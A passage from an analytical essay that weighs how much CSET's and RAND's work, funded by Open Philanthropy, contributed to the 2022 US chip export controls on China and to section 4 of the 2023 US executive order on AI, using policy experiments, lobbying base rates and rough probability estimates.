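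The mayors also heard good news, whereas Guglielmo Briscese and John List, economists at the University of Chicago, studied how policymakers respond to research showing that an existing policy doesn't work. They showed policymakers the results of a large field experiment on incentives to open college savings accounts, which had found no effect. The policymakers had been too optimistic about the incentives and revised their views, but they became less keen on running experiments. Briscese and List have since planned a follow-up with state policymakers to explore whether worries about reputation and accountability explain such reactions. Much AI safety advice is similarly unwelcome because it asks officials to slow or restrict something they hope will bring growth or military advantage.

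Experiments on AI since 2021 have mostly looked at what lawmakers want. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2025 conference paper on South Korea's National Assembly that used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random. This method can show which kinds of AI regulation legislators prefer, but not whether advice would change their preferences. Schiff also leads a $210,000 project, funded by the US National Science Foundation until 2028, on how research about AI and jobs influences people's beliefs and regulatory preferences. This is closer to what think tanks do, but changing beliefs and preferences doesn't necessarily change the law.

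### Why nobody has run the experiment in Washington

*Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) is a working paper from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and reviews studies of what works in development. The reviewers collected 56 impact evaluations of advocacy, all of which dealt with attempts to change the behaviour of individuals or groups. They found no impact evaluation of an attempt to change policy that was theory-based, meaning that it measured effects along a stated theory of change.

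Across the 56 studies, success was correlated with who did the advocating, who delivered the message and through which channel, whether the advocates offered incentives, and whether the message compared its audience with another population. These programmes were aimed at ordinary people, so the correlations offer little guidance on how to persuade a Senate committee. Although the review appeared four years before the Brazilian study, its main finding still applies to American think tanks, because the mayors in that randomised trial work in a very different setting from Congress.

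Part of the difficulty is the small number of cases. Brazil has thousands of mayors and the United States has thousands of state legislators, which is one reason Schiff and Schiff chose them. But there is only one Congress and one president, so a researcher can't compare randomly assigned groups with and without CSET. A think tank would also have to agree to withhold its best advice from some of the people it most wants to reach.

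Evaluators who rely on observation instead face several problems, which Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017) describe in *Refining advocacy assessment*, drawing on their own work on advocacy programmes. Most advocacy consists of conversations, often unrecorded, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate or play down what was achieved, so an evaluator doesn't know which way their accounts are biased. The same small group of people may also move between government, nonprofits and funders for years, which leaves few independent witnesses. Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley also found that large policies often passed during programmes lasting four to ten years, but that the groundwork for those policies began before the programmes did. An evaluator who counted the policies passed during a grant would therefore credit the grant with other people's earlier work.

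Naeve and colleagues suggest rigorously testing the critical links in a theory of change separately when the whole can't be tested. The American and Brazilian experiments happen to do roughly this for attention, positions and adoption. Their results can't meaningfully be multiplied to estimate the effect of a whole campaign, because they come from different people, subjects and countries.

### How often lobbying campaigns succeed

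The closest thing to a base rate for policy change in Washington comes from an observational study by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) covers 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government around the turn of the century. The researchers interviewed lobbyists and officials and tracked each issue for four years. On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed at all by the end. When it did change, the change was more often substantial than small.

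Policy changed in the remaining 40% of cases, but some of those changes would have happened without any lobbying, and particular lobbyists had opposed others. A given group's chance of seeing its preferred policy pass within four years is therefore below 40%, unless the group picks causes that are already likely to succeed.

Baumgartner and his co-authors also found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. That rules out the idea that money usually decides the outcome, but money could still have an effect that a funder would be very happy with. If half of all campaigns are rich, and rich campaigns succeed 50% of the time and poor ones 30%, wealth makes a difference of 20 points but explains only about 4% of the variation in results. A difference of ten points explains about 1%.

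The correlation could understate the effect of money if groups spend most on the hardest fights, or overstate it if they give to causes that are already winning. Resources on opposing sides can also cancel out. The correlation therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of an extra $1 million. The study also concerns lobbying campaigns in general, while a think tank like CSET mainly offers its judgement.

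### A starting estimate for a think tank in Washington

The ten-point effect in Brazil is the only effect on an adopted policy measured in these studies, so it is a natural starting point. But more people must agree to a federal law than to a reminder letter. If a bill needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president, and each has an independent 70% chance of consenting, the bill has a 34% chance of becoming law. A think tank that raises one of those three chances by ten points raises the bill's chance to 39%, a gain of five points. If it raises all three by ten points, the gain is 17 points.

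As these invented numbers illustrate, sustained contact might justify a higher figure than the experiments do. The Schiffs sent one email and held one webinar, while CSET's founding grant paid for five years of reports and briefings aimed at several parts of the government. But an official who is already persuaded can't be persuaded again, and the first briefing may have most of the effect. A regulation or an executive order also needs fewer people's agreement than a statute, so advice to the right office could have more influence on those.

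Staff inside government are another reason for optimism. A Rutgers (2024) project on legislators with scientific training starts from the idea that the most influential go-betweens may be those already in government, because they have established relationships and routine access. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but Zelizer's experiment fits it, since he worked for a caucus and his message seems to have spread through trusted colleagues. It is the strongest case for the fellowships. However, an agency that hires a fellow would usually have hired someone else otherwise, and that person might have given similar advice.

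Experts are scarce in a new field, which should help the first ones to enter it. In 2019 few American organisations had many people working full-time on AI and national security. In a draft paper on academic witnesses in Congress, Dye argues that academics have an incentive to study problems that other experts avoid. But he attributes their testimony on novel issues to a change in who testifies, not to a broader demand for expertise. If he is right, a think tank with few rivals will get a larger share of the invitations to testify, but Congress won't necessarily listen more carefully.

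National security decisions, however, differ from those in the experiments. The officials who make them have classified intelligence, their own analysts and strong views about rival countries, so a public report adds less to their knowledge than a presentation on tax letters adds to a mayor's. High stakes may make these officials read more carefully, but they also bring in cabinet members, allies and presidents with motives that no report will change. The tax letters in Brazil faced no paid lobbying, whereas a restriction on a profitable technology threatens companies that can afford lobbyists, and the study of 98 issues suggests that defenders of existing policy usually have the advantage.

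The reasons for a lower estimate seem stronger for a single contested decision. A fair starting estimate is that a good think tank working hard on one federal policy raises its chance of adoption by one to five percentage points. No study has measured this effect, so the estimate is a judgement. It is well below the ten points assumed in the previous section's worked example, which would require special reasons, such as an official who had asked for exactly this advice and had the power to act on it.

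A small effect on each policy can still add up. A think tank that works on 20 policies and raises each one's chance of passing by two points will add 0.4 policies on average, and if the efforts are independent, it has about a one in three chance of adding at least one. That could suit a hits-based funder well. But if eight of the 20 would have passed anyway, the think tank will have about eight successes to show its donors and will have caused almost none of them.

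The same reasoning gives starting odds that a think tank was decisive for a policy that passed. Suppose the policy had a 40% chance without the think tank and a 42% chance with it, and that the think tank's work never turned anyone against the policy. In 100 such cases, 42 policies pass on average, and the think tank was decisive in two of them. The odds that it was decisive are therefore 2 to 40, or 1 to 20. To reach even odds, an evaluator would need evidence 20 times as likely if the think tank was decisive as if it wasn't. The table shows how the odds vary.

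| Chance without the think tank | Rise | Odds that it was decisive, if the policy passed | Strength of evidence needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points | 1 to 4 | 4 times |
| 40% | 5 points | 1 to 8 | 8 times |
| 40% | 2 points | 1 to 20 | 20 times |
| 10% | 2 points | 1 to 5 | 5 times |

The last row matters most for the export controls of October 2022. A think tank deserves more credit for an unexpected policy than for one that was already likely, even if its advice had the same effect on both. CSET's admirers therefore have to show both that officials used its research and that the controls would have been improbable without it.

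## Did CSET's work bring about the 2022 chip export controls?

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China's chip and AI industries. The rule covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the machines that make them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Companies could no longer sell the best graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI systems, to any customer in China. CNAS (2022), a Washington defence policy think tank, explained that the ban also reached GPUs made abroad because BIS had applied its foreign direct product rule, which gives it authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology. In the New York Times, Swanson (2022) described the rules as far wider in scope than the Trump administration's measures against the Chinese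 telecoms company Huawei.

### The case for CSET

Chip factories use machines called lithography scanners to print circuits onto silicon with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation, immersion scanners, comes from the Netherlands and Japan. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) examined what would happen if China could not buy such machines. Saif Khan was a researcher at CSET, and the paper used CSET's data on chip costs. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and China had about 2%. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three countries stopped supplying the tools for chips with transistors of 45 nanometres or less, China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for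 quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned the idea into specific options for officials. He compared cut-offs at 45, 28, 16 and 5 nanometres and worked out which countries would have to agree to each control. He noted that licensing officers usually approved exports even of controlled equipment, so he recommended a "presumptive denial" of licences for EUV and immersion scanners.

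The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) is the fullest account of what followed. Its two reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. By 2021 Khan, Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had joined the Biden administration. All four had worked at CSET or written for it. Chhabra became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Several former officials called him a key architect of the controls because he got four departments and the White House to cooperate. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told the reporters that CSET and the National Security Commission on AI had been the two most influential bodies outside government.

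According to personnel records published in April 2026 and reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used the IPA to borrow Buchanan from Georgetown, where Buchanan directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it monthly. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, while Open Philanthropy had funded, at most, the earlier work that made him a candidate.

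Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no legal or ethical rules and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior staff. He added that Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. Senator Ted Cruz had alleged in 2024 that staff lent to the government served their organisations' funders, but the Examiner cautioned that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors dictated their views. Donors often choose people who already agree with them. The records show who employed and paid Buchanan, but not what he contributed to the chip rule.

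### What Washington was already doing

The American effort to keep EUV scanners out of China began before CSET existed. It started in 2018, after the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one to a Chinese customer, according to NL Times. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves, found none, and held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* also reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister. The Dutch did not renew the licence in 2019. Khan and Flynn praised that decision the next year as a "commendable start" to the approach they recommended.

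The Trump administration also developed the legal tools. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars American companies from selling to a named firm without a licence. Companies got round this by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration extended the foreign direct product rule to cover Huawei's foreign suppliers, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's best chips. It then added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the American effort to tighten chip controls from 2018. By October 2020 there was enough policy to fill a paper on existing controls and trends, Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020).

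Congress had its own advisers, the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt. In March 2021 the commission recommended that the United States coordinate with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment (The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*). It asked for a "presumptive denial" of licences for tools that make chips at 16 nanometres and below, "particularly EUV equipment and ArF immersion lithography equipment" (van Gerven, *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*). ArF refers to the argon fluoride laser in immersion scanners.

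Khan had used almost the same terms two months earlier. The commission may have taken them from him, in which case CSET deserves some credit for the commission's influence. But Matheny sat on the commission before CSET opened, so he could have argued for such controls there even without CSET.

Others reached the same view by other routes. Chris McGuire led research at the commission and then joined the administration. McGuire (2025) told Congress that he had worked on export controls at the commission, the State Department and the White House. He told The Wire China that Trump's officials had already shown that the government had the legal tools to cut China off. CNAS also urged the government to deepen equipment controls together with allies. The most senior figure was Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whom Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into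 Focus*, called an architect of the policy.

### Testing the rival explanations

The table applies the process-tracing tests from the Nunn-Lugar case to the main claims on each side.

| Claim | Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET gave officials the idea of blocking lithography exports | Hoop: no such policy before CSET's work | The campaign against the Dutch sale began in 2018 | Fails |
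| CSET's papers were the blueprint for the rule | Hoop: the rule follows their main advice | It follows much of their advice on equipment and contradicts them on chips | Fails as a whole |
| CSET's former staff and authors shaped the rule | Hoop: they held relevant posts during the drafting | Khan, Chhabra and Buchanan had joined the administration by 2021 | Passes |
| CSET's former staff and authors shaped the rule | Smoking-gun: officials from other departments credit them | A former Commerce official says Chhabra had a clear purpose from his first day | Comes close |
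| Some new controls would have come without CSET | Hoop: others already wanted them | Trump's officials and the commission did | Passes |
| This particular rule would have come without CSET | Smoking-gun: an earlier plan for a country-wide AI chip ban from people with no link to CSET | Nobody has published one | Open |

CSET's papers were not a blueprint for the 2022 rule, because Khan had argued against its most famous provision. He wanted the United States and its allies to "broadly permit" chip exports to China for peaceful commercial uses, and to refuse them for military systems, surveillance and similar purposes. Khan and Flynn had warned that if Chinese companies could not import chips, they would buy from Chinese factories and help those factories grow. Khan also advised against acting alone when other countries sold the same goods. In 2022 BIS blocked exports of the best AI chips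 to every customer in China, before the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to join.

BIS followed Khan's advice more closely on equipment, though with an important omission. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the controls cover chips, the tools for making them, and the components for building those tools. Khan had recommended controlling the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers that go into EUV scanners. But he had also put immersion scanners beside EUV at the top of his list, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes a critical gap in the 2022 controls on immersion scanners. Chinese chipmakers have continued to acquire and repurpose these older machines.

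Khan argued in his paper that by restricting its own toolmakers, the United States would put "skin in the game" and so draw in the Dutch and Japanese. In October 2022 Alan Estevez, the Commerce official responsible for BIS, used the same phrase to explain why the government had gone first. The phrase is common in Washington, so the match is weak evidence of the paper's influence at best.

The stronger evidence is that Khan helped design the controls. He later defended the limits on chips, telling The Wire China that unlimited sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would be "tantamount to canceling" the policy. He may have changed his mind since 2021, or his superiors may have wanted more than he had proposed. In either case, comparing CSET's recommendations with the text of the rule would miss the main way CSET could have influenced it, which is through its people.

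However, the presence of CSET's people is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems. An administration that had already decided to tighten controls would have looked for specialists in chip supply chains, and there were few in 2021. The Wire China reports that the group received instructions to start work on equipment controls during Biden's transition, but does not name the person who gave them. If it was Sullivan, and he had reached his view independently, CSET supplied skilled staff for someone else's decision. If he had formed that view by reading Khan, CSET deserves much more credit. Memos from the transition would come closest to settling this.

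Chhabra's career raises a similar doubt. Brookings, the think tank that had published Khan and Flynn's paper, hosted him a week before the rule came out, and his host welcomed him "back" (Brookings 2022). Someone with ties to several institutions might have reached the same post through any of them.

### Whether, when and in what form

CSET could have affected whether the United States imposed new controls, how soon it did so, and what they contained. The evidence differs for each.

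Some broad tightening of export controls was very likely even without CSET, because both parties supported it, the legal tools existed, and Congress's own commission had asked for it. If the chance of a major new restriction on chips or chipmaking equipment by the end of 2024 was 85% without CSET and 88% with it, then the odds that CSET was decisive, given that the restrictions came, are 3 to 85, or about 1 to 28. No evidence in the record is nearly strong enough to make those odds even.

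The timing of the controls depended a lot on events unrelated to CSET. Biden had approved them by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow. Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China sent warships and fired missiles into the waters around the island. A former official told The Wire China that steps already "well under way became all the more urgent". That month the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 in China. The restrictions became public on 1 September, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* recounts.

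CSET may have helped officials have a rule ready when the crisis came. Khan had spent about two years working out which machines mattered, who made them and how China might replace them, and the drafting could have taken longer without that work. The delay probably would not have been very long, because the commission's report appeared in March 2021 and ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI at the end of November 2022. It seems plausible that CSET's work sped up the controls by a few months to a year.

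Speeding up the controls would have had a much smaller effect than bringing them about. After the rule came out, Nvidia designed two weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, and sold them until BIS banned them too in October 2023. A year's delay would have let Chinese companies buy H100s instead of H800s and given them another year of easier access to American chipmaking tools.

CSET's people had more room to affect the content of the controls. A 2023 dispute shows that the views of White House staff mattered. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and three other agencies rejected this. With different staff, the White House might have sided with Commerce, in 2022 as well as in 2023. This argument is a little weaker because the three other agencies also wanted stricter controls.

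Suppose that the chance of a country-wide ban on the best AI chips in 2022 was 45% with CSET's former staff and authors in their posts and 30% with other people in them. This 15-point effect is larger than the one to five points a think tank can usually expect, because the people who had studied the problem were now helping to write the rule. Suppose also that there was an even chance that the same people would have held the same posts if CSET had never existed. The chance of the ban without CSET is then halfway between 30% and 45%, or 37.5%. On these assumptions, CSET added 7.5 of the 45 points, so given that the ban happened, there is a one in six chance that CSET was decisive.

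These inputs are judgements, and a sceptic could reasonably halve the estimated effect. Even on an estimate generous to CSET, the same ban would more likely than not have come without it.

The work may also have had an unplanned effect on export controls against Russia. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the government shouldn't use against Russia the method it was preparing for China. The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. If CSET's former staff deserve part of the credit for the China plan, they may deserve a little for the Russia controls too, although the Huawei measures had already shown how the rule worked.

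### Whether CSET needed Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy can claim credit for CSET's influence only if CSET needed its money. The Hoya named two other donors, the Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network, without giving sums. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* lists $3 million over three years, starting in March 2022. That is about $1 million a year, compared with $11 million a year from Open Philanthropy's founding grant alone. The Hewlett money was for Buchanan's old project on AI and cybersecurity. It arrived more than a year after Khan's main papers and at about the time that Biden approved the controls, so it can't explain the papers or the approval. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* lists another $275,000 for general support in October 2024.

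Another donor is therefore unlikely to have launched CSET at the same size in 2019. But the chip research was a small part of what CSET did. A think tank a tenth as large could have hired Khan and published his papers, and Brookings was willing to publish one of them. Matheny had run IARPA and sat on the commission, so he might have got a senior White House job from almost anywhere. The clearest result of the large grant was an institution that employed or published several future officials within two years. That probably helped them agree on a plan and recommend each other for posts, as Matheny did for Buchanan.

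If there was a 20% chance that someone else would have funded an equivalent CSET, the chance that Open Philanthropy was decisive for the chip ban falls from about 17% to 13%. That could still be an excellent result for a hits-based funder if the ban did good.

### Did the controls do good?

Supporters of the controls say advanced AI will give military and intelligence advantages, so the United States should not sell China the means to build it. McGuire told Congress that the success of these policies could determine which country leads in future technologies. The American Enterprise Institute argues that the controls have worked where governments enforced them fully. China has no access to EUV scanners, Huawei makes only a fraction of what the American-led industry makes, and Chinese AI companies lack the computing power to serve customers around the world.

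Critics think the controls are pushing China to replace American technology. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that the restrictions had limited China's access to equipment for next-generation production, but that China was investing more in its own chips and buying less from American firms, which leaves those firms less to spend on research. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* was more critical and said that limits on American toolmakers had "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace them. Khan and Flynn had predicted in 2020 that equipment companies would lose little or no revenue in the long term, because the demand lost in China would move to factories elsewhere. Their prediction covers a longer period than the CSIS papers do, and it is too early to test it.

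People who worry about AI catastrophes have another reason for doubt. A lead over China could make AI development safer if American companies used it to slow down and test their systems, but more dangerous if China responded by hurrying, cutting corners and refusing to negotiate. Sullivan's stated aim three weeks before the rule was to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and he did not suggest using it to develop AI more cautiously. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*, a National Bureau of Asian Research interview, discusses the argument that countries which depend on each other's trade are less likely to fight. The interviewee replied that the United States could design controls to keep some chokepoints in reserve.

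Under Khan's original plan, China would have gone on buying American chips, and Washington would have kept more leverage because it could have threatened to cut off the supply. CNAS (2023) described the actual rule as a bet that hurting China's technology now was worth more than keeping that leverage. So someone could admire CSET's papers and still think its former staff helped write a bad rule.

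Open Philanthropy had its own reasons to be unsure that the controls did good. It had founded CSET partly because it thought officials cared too much about technological superiority. In his 2020 review, Muehlhauser listed a paper by Khan among the work he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome from AI, but he added in a footnote that the effect was presumably very small and that it was usually still somewhat uncertain whether the effect was good or bad. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a reader who is 55% confident that the controls did good would count a tenth of their value when judging the grant, and one who is 80% confident would count six tenths.

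### What has lasted

Trump's second administration at first planned to go further than Biden had. In February 2025, *Trump seeks to toughen Biden chip controls China* (Leonard, 2025) reported that officials were drafting tougher curbs and pressing the Japanese and Dutch to stop their engineers from servicing machines in China. The administration's first major reversal was of Biden's AI diffusion rule, not the 2022 controls. The diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, days before Biden left office, would have put licensing requirements on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attacked the rule, and the Commerce Department withdrew it in May.

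The Washington Examiner's article on Buchanan conflates the 2022 controls with the diffusion rule. It describes his part in restricting chip exports to China and then says that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The administration rescinded the diffusion rule, but the 2022 controls remained in place. An evaluator who took the article's sentence at face value would wrongly conclude that the policy most often credited to CSET lasted less than three years.

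The administration did weaken chip limits in other ways. Nvidia's H20 was weak enough to fall outside Biden's controls. Trump's officials restricted it in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July, according to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025). In August Trump asked for 15% of the revenue in exchange. A Trump official pointed out that the H20 still needed a licence, which it had not under Biden, while former Biden officials said they would eventually have banned it. In December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and Biden's officials had hurried in 2022 to keep China from getting the H100.

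The offices behind the controls have also shrunk. Trump closed the National Security Council directorate that Chhabra had led, and by September 2025 BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences. Influence that depends on having particular people in government can disappear when the administration changes. The administration also bargained with controls, restricting chip design software in May 2025 and lifting the limits in July after China agreed to resume some rare earth sales. In 2021 Khan had also suggested trading away controls, but he wanted China to give up its chip subsidies in return.

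Equipment controls have lasted better. In August 2025 the administration tightened them by requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences for shipments to their own factories in China. The American Enterprise Institute's June 2026 paper treats the denial of EUV scanners as a success that still holds, and recommends that the government close the gap in immersion scanners. CSET contributed least to the EUV policy, which began in 2018, before CSET existed. Trump has most loosened the ban on selling the best AI chips to anyone in China, which is where CSET's former staff had the best chance of making a difference.

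## Did RAND's work shape the 2023 US executive order on AI?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, a year after the chip controls. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) opens with eight principles, ranging from civil rights to the government's own use of AI, but the dispute over RAND is about section 4, on safety and security. RAND does not deny that it helped with the order. It is harder to say how much RAND contributed, whether the White House would have written much the same order without it, and what remained of the order after Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

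### What RAND did

Politico reported on RAND's role in December 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated its findings in a letter to RAND's president, Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). According to Cruz, Matheny said a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico found that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had given initial recommendations for some provisions. Both versions could be true, because outside experts often send officials recommendations as draft text.

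Cruz was a hostile source who described the order as a plan to control speech and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. His letter is a poor guide to how large RAND's role was, but it is still useful as evidence that RAND had one. RAND conceded the role, and it had little reason to invent one that was getting it into trouble.

Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee as a senior information scientist at RAND six weeks before the order. He had managed research programmes at IARPA, Matheny's old agency, and had then worked on technology in the Biden White House. So some of the drafts probably came from someone who had recently done similar work in the White House.

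### What section 4 required

Section 4.2 required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government their training plans, the steps they took to protect a model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, notes that Biden took his authority for this requirement from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

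Until the Commerce Department wrote more precise criteria, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could run 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models.

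Section 4.4 dealt with synthetic DNA. Someone could try to order pieces of a dangerous virus from the commercial suppliers that sell DNA to laboratories. The order required the White House science office to design a framework for screening both the sequences and the customers. Agencies that fund biological research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, but this requirement did not cover buyers without federal money.

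### How closely the order followed RAND

Matheny and Alstott had made similar proposals in public. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023, Matheny asked the Pentagon to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He repeated the reporting idea to a House committee that June (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). In September, Alstott made six recommendations (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). The order took up most of Alstott's subjects in a weaker form and left out his most demanding proposal, although Cruz wrote that it adopted all six.

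| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Report clusters of over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Required reports on much larger clusters, and planned checks on foreign cloud customers | Partly |
| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Made developers report how they protected them, with the same threshold | Partly |
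| Have independent assessors review frontier models, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report their own test results | No |
| Create a safe harbour for companies and agencies to share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour | No |
| Make suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that produce it check their customers | Ordered a framework that included customer checks, for federally funded buyers | Partly |
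| Screen synthetic DNA above a length such as 50 base pairs | Ordered a screening framework but set no length | Partly |

The cluster threshold did not come from RAND's public proposals. Matheny suggested 1,000 chips and Alstott 10,000. The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second requires roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The separate threshold for biological models does not appear in any of the three testimonies either.

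10²⁶ is a better match. Matheny's April figure was 10²⁷ "bit operations". If he multiplied each operation by the number of bits it handles, as the October 2022 chip rule did for chip speed, his figure equals about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations at 16 bits each. By June he had settled on 10²⁶ operations, and Alstott kept that figure.

But officials could have reached 10²⁶ without reading either of them. Alstott described it as several times more than anyone had used before. Anyone who wanted a round number just above what the largest model so far had used would probably have chosen it, and other people worried about AI were discussing caps at that level in 2023. Suppose officials who copied RAND were certain to write 10²⁶, and officials who hadn't heard of RAND had a 50% chance of writing it. Then the match only doubles the odds that they copied RAND. An evaluator who began with 30% confidence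 that they did would end with 46%.

The choice of law is stronger evidence. In April, Matheny named the Defense Production Act as a way to get reports on clusters, training runs and models, and in October Biden used it to get reports on all three. White House lawyers could have thought of it themselves, because the Commerce Department had long used the Act to survey defence suppliers. Still, a match on both the law and what it covered is less likely to be a coincidence than a match on a round number. The best evidence would be a comparison of RAND's drafts with any text the White House had before it received them. Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order.

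### What the White House already had

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the voluntary promises that seven AI companies made to Biden in July 2023. Several of them reappear in section 4 of the executive order. The companies agreed to let insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also agreed to guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, and to work towards sharing information about risks with governments.

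The promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market. Alstott's cut-off was the same but expressed in operations, so an official who turned the July text into a number might well have written 10²⁶. The document also calls the promises a first step towards binding obligations. In a fact sheet issued the same day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said it was already developing an executive order.

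The White House had decided to act, and had chosen most of the order's subjects, at least three months before issuing it. RAND may have influenced those choices too, since Matheny's April testimony came first. But the administration had its own experts, among them Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought in from Georgetown. RAND had more room to influence the order's compute threshold, compulsory reporting and provisions on DNA suppliers, because the companies' promises included none of these.

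RAND's work probably made the least difference on DNA screening, because the health department had published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010 and biosecurity specialists had been asking for something stronger ever since. On computing thresholds, other people in Washington and in AI safety had similar ideas. Two days before Matheny testified in April, Muehlhauser (2023) published a personal list of goals, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. The first, which Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reprinted, was to control exports of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as the amount $1 billion could buy. The second was to require security features in advanced chips, and Matheny's testimony also proposed research on controls built into chips.

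Muehlhauser recommended some of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, so critics could read this overlap as a funder's ideas reaching the Senate through a grantee. It could equally mean that two people who had known each other's work for years had come to agree, and that Muehlhauser funded Matheny partly for that reason. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

RAND probably did not cause the order or choose its subjects. It seems to have given officials who already wanted to regulate a detailed way to do it, with a legal basis and some of the wording. If the chance of compulsory reporting above a compute threshold was 75% with RAND's help and 60% without it, then, given that the provision appeared, there is a one in five chance that RAND was decisive. A 15-point effect is a generous estimate for a think tank, but RAND was supplying text to officials who had the power to use it.

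### What the gifts added

Critics of RAND point out that Open Philanthropy's first gift for this work came in April 2023, the same month as Matheny's reporting proposal. He had proposed nothing of the kind when he appeared before the House intelligence committee in February. But the transcript published by RAND (2023) shows that he was already talking about AI and synthetic biology, and that he warned of engineered viruses that could kill many millions. He recommended better intelligence to that committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. GPT-4 also came out between the two hearings and made Congress much more interested in regulating AI.

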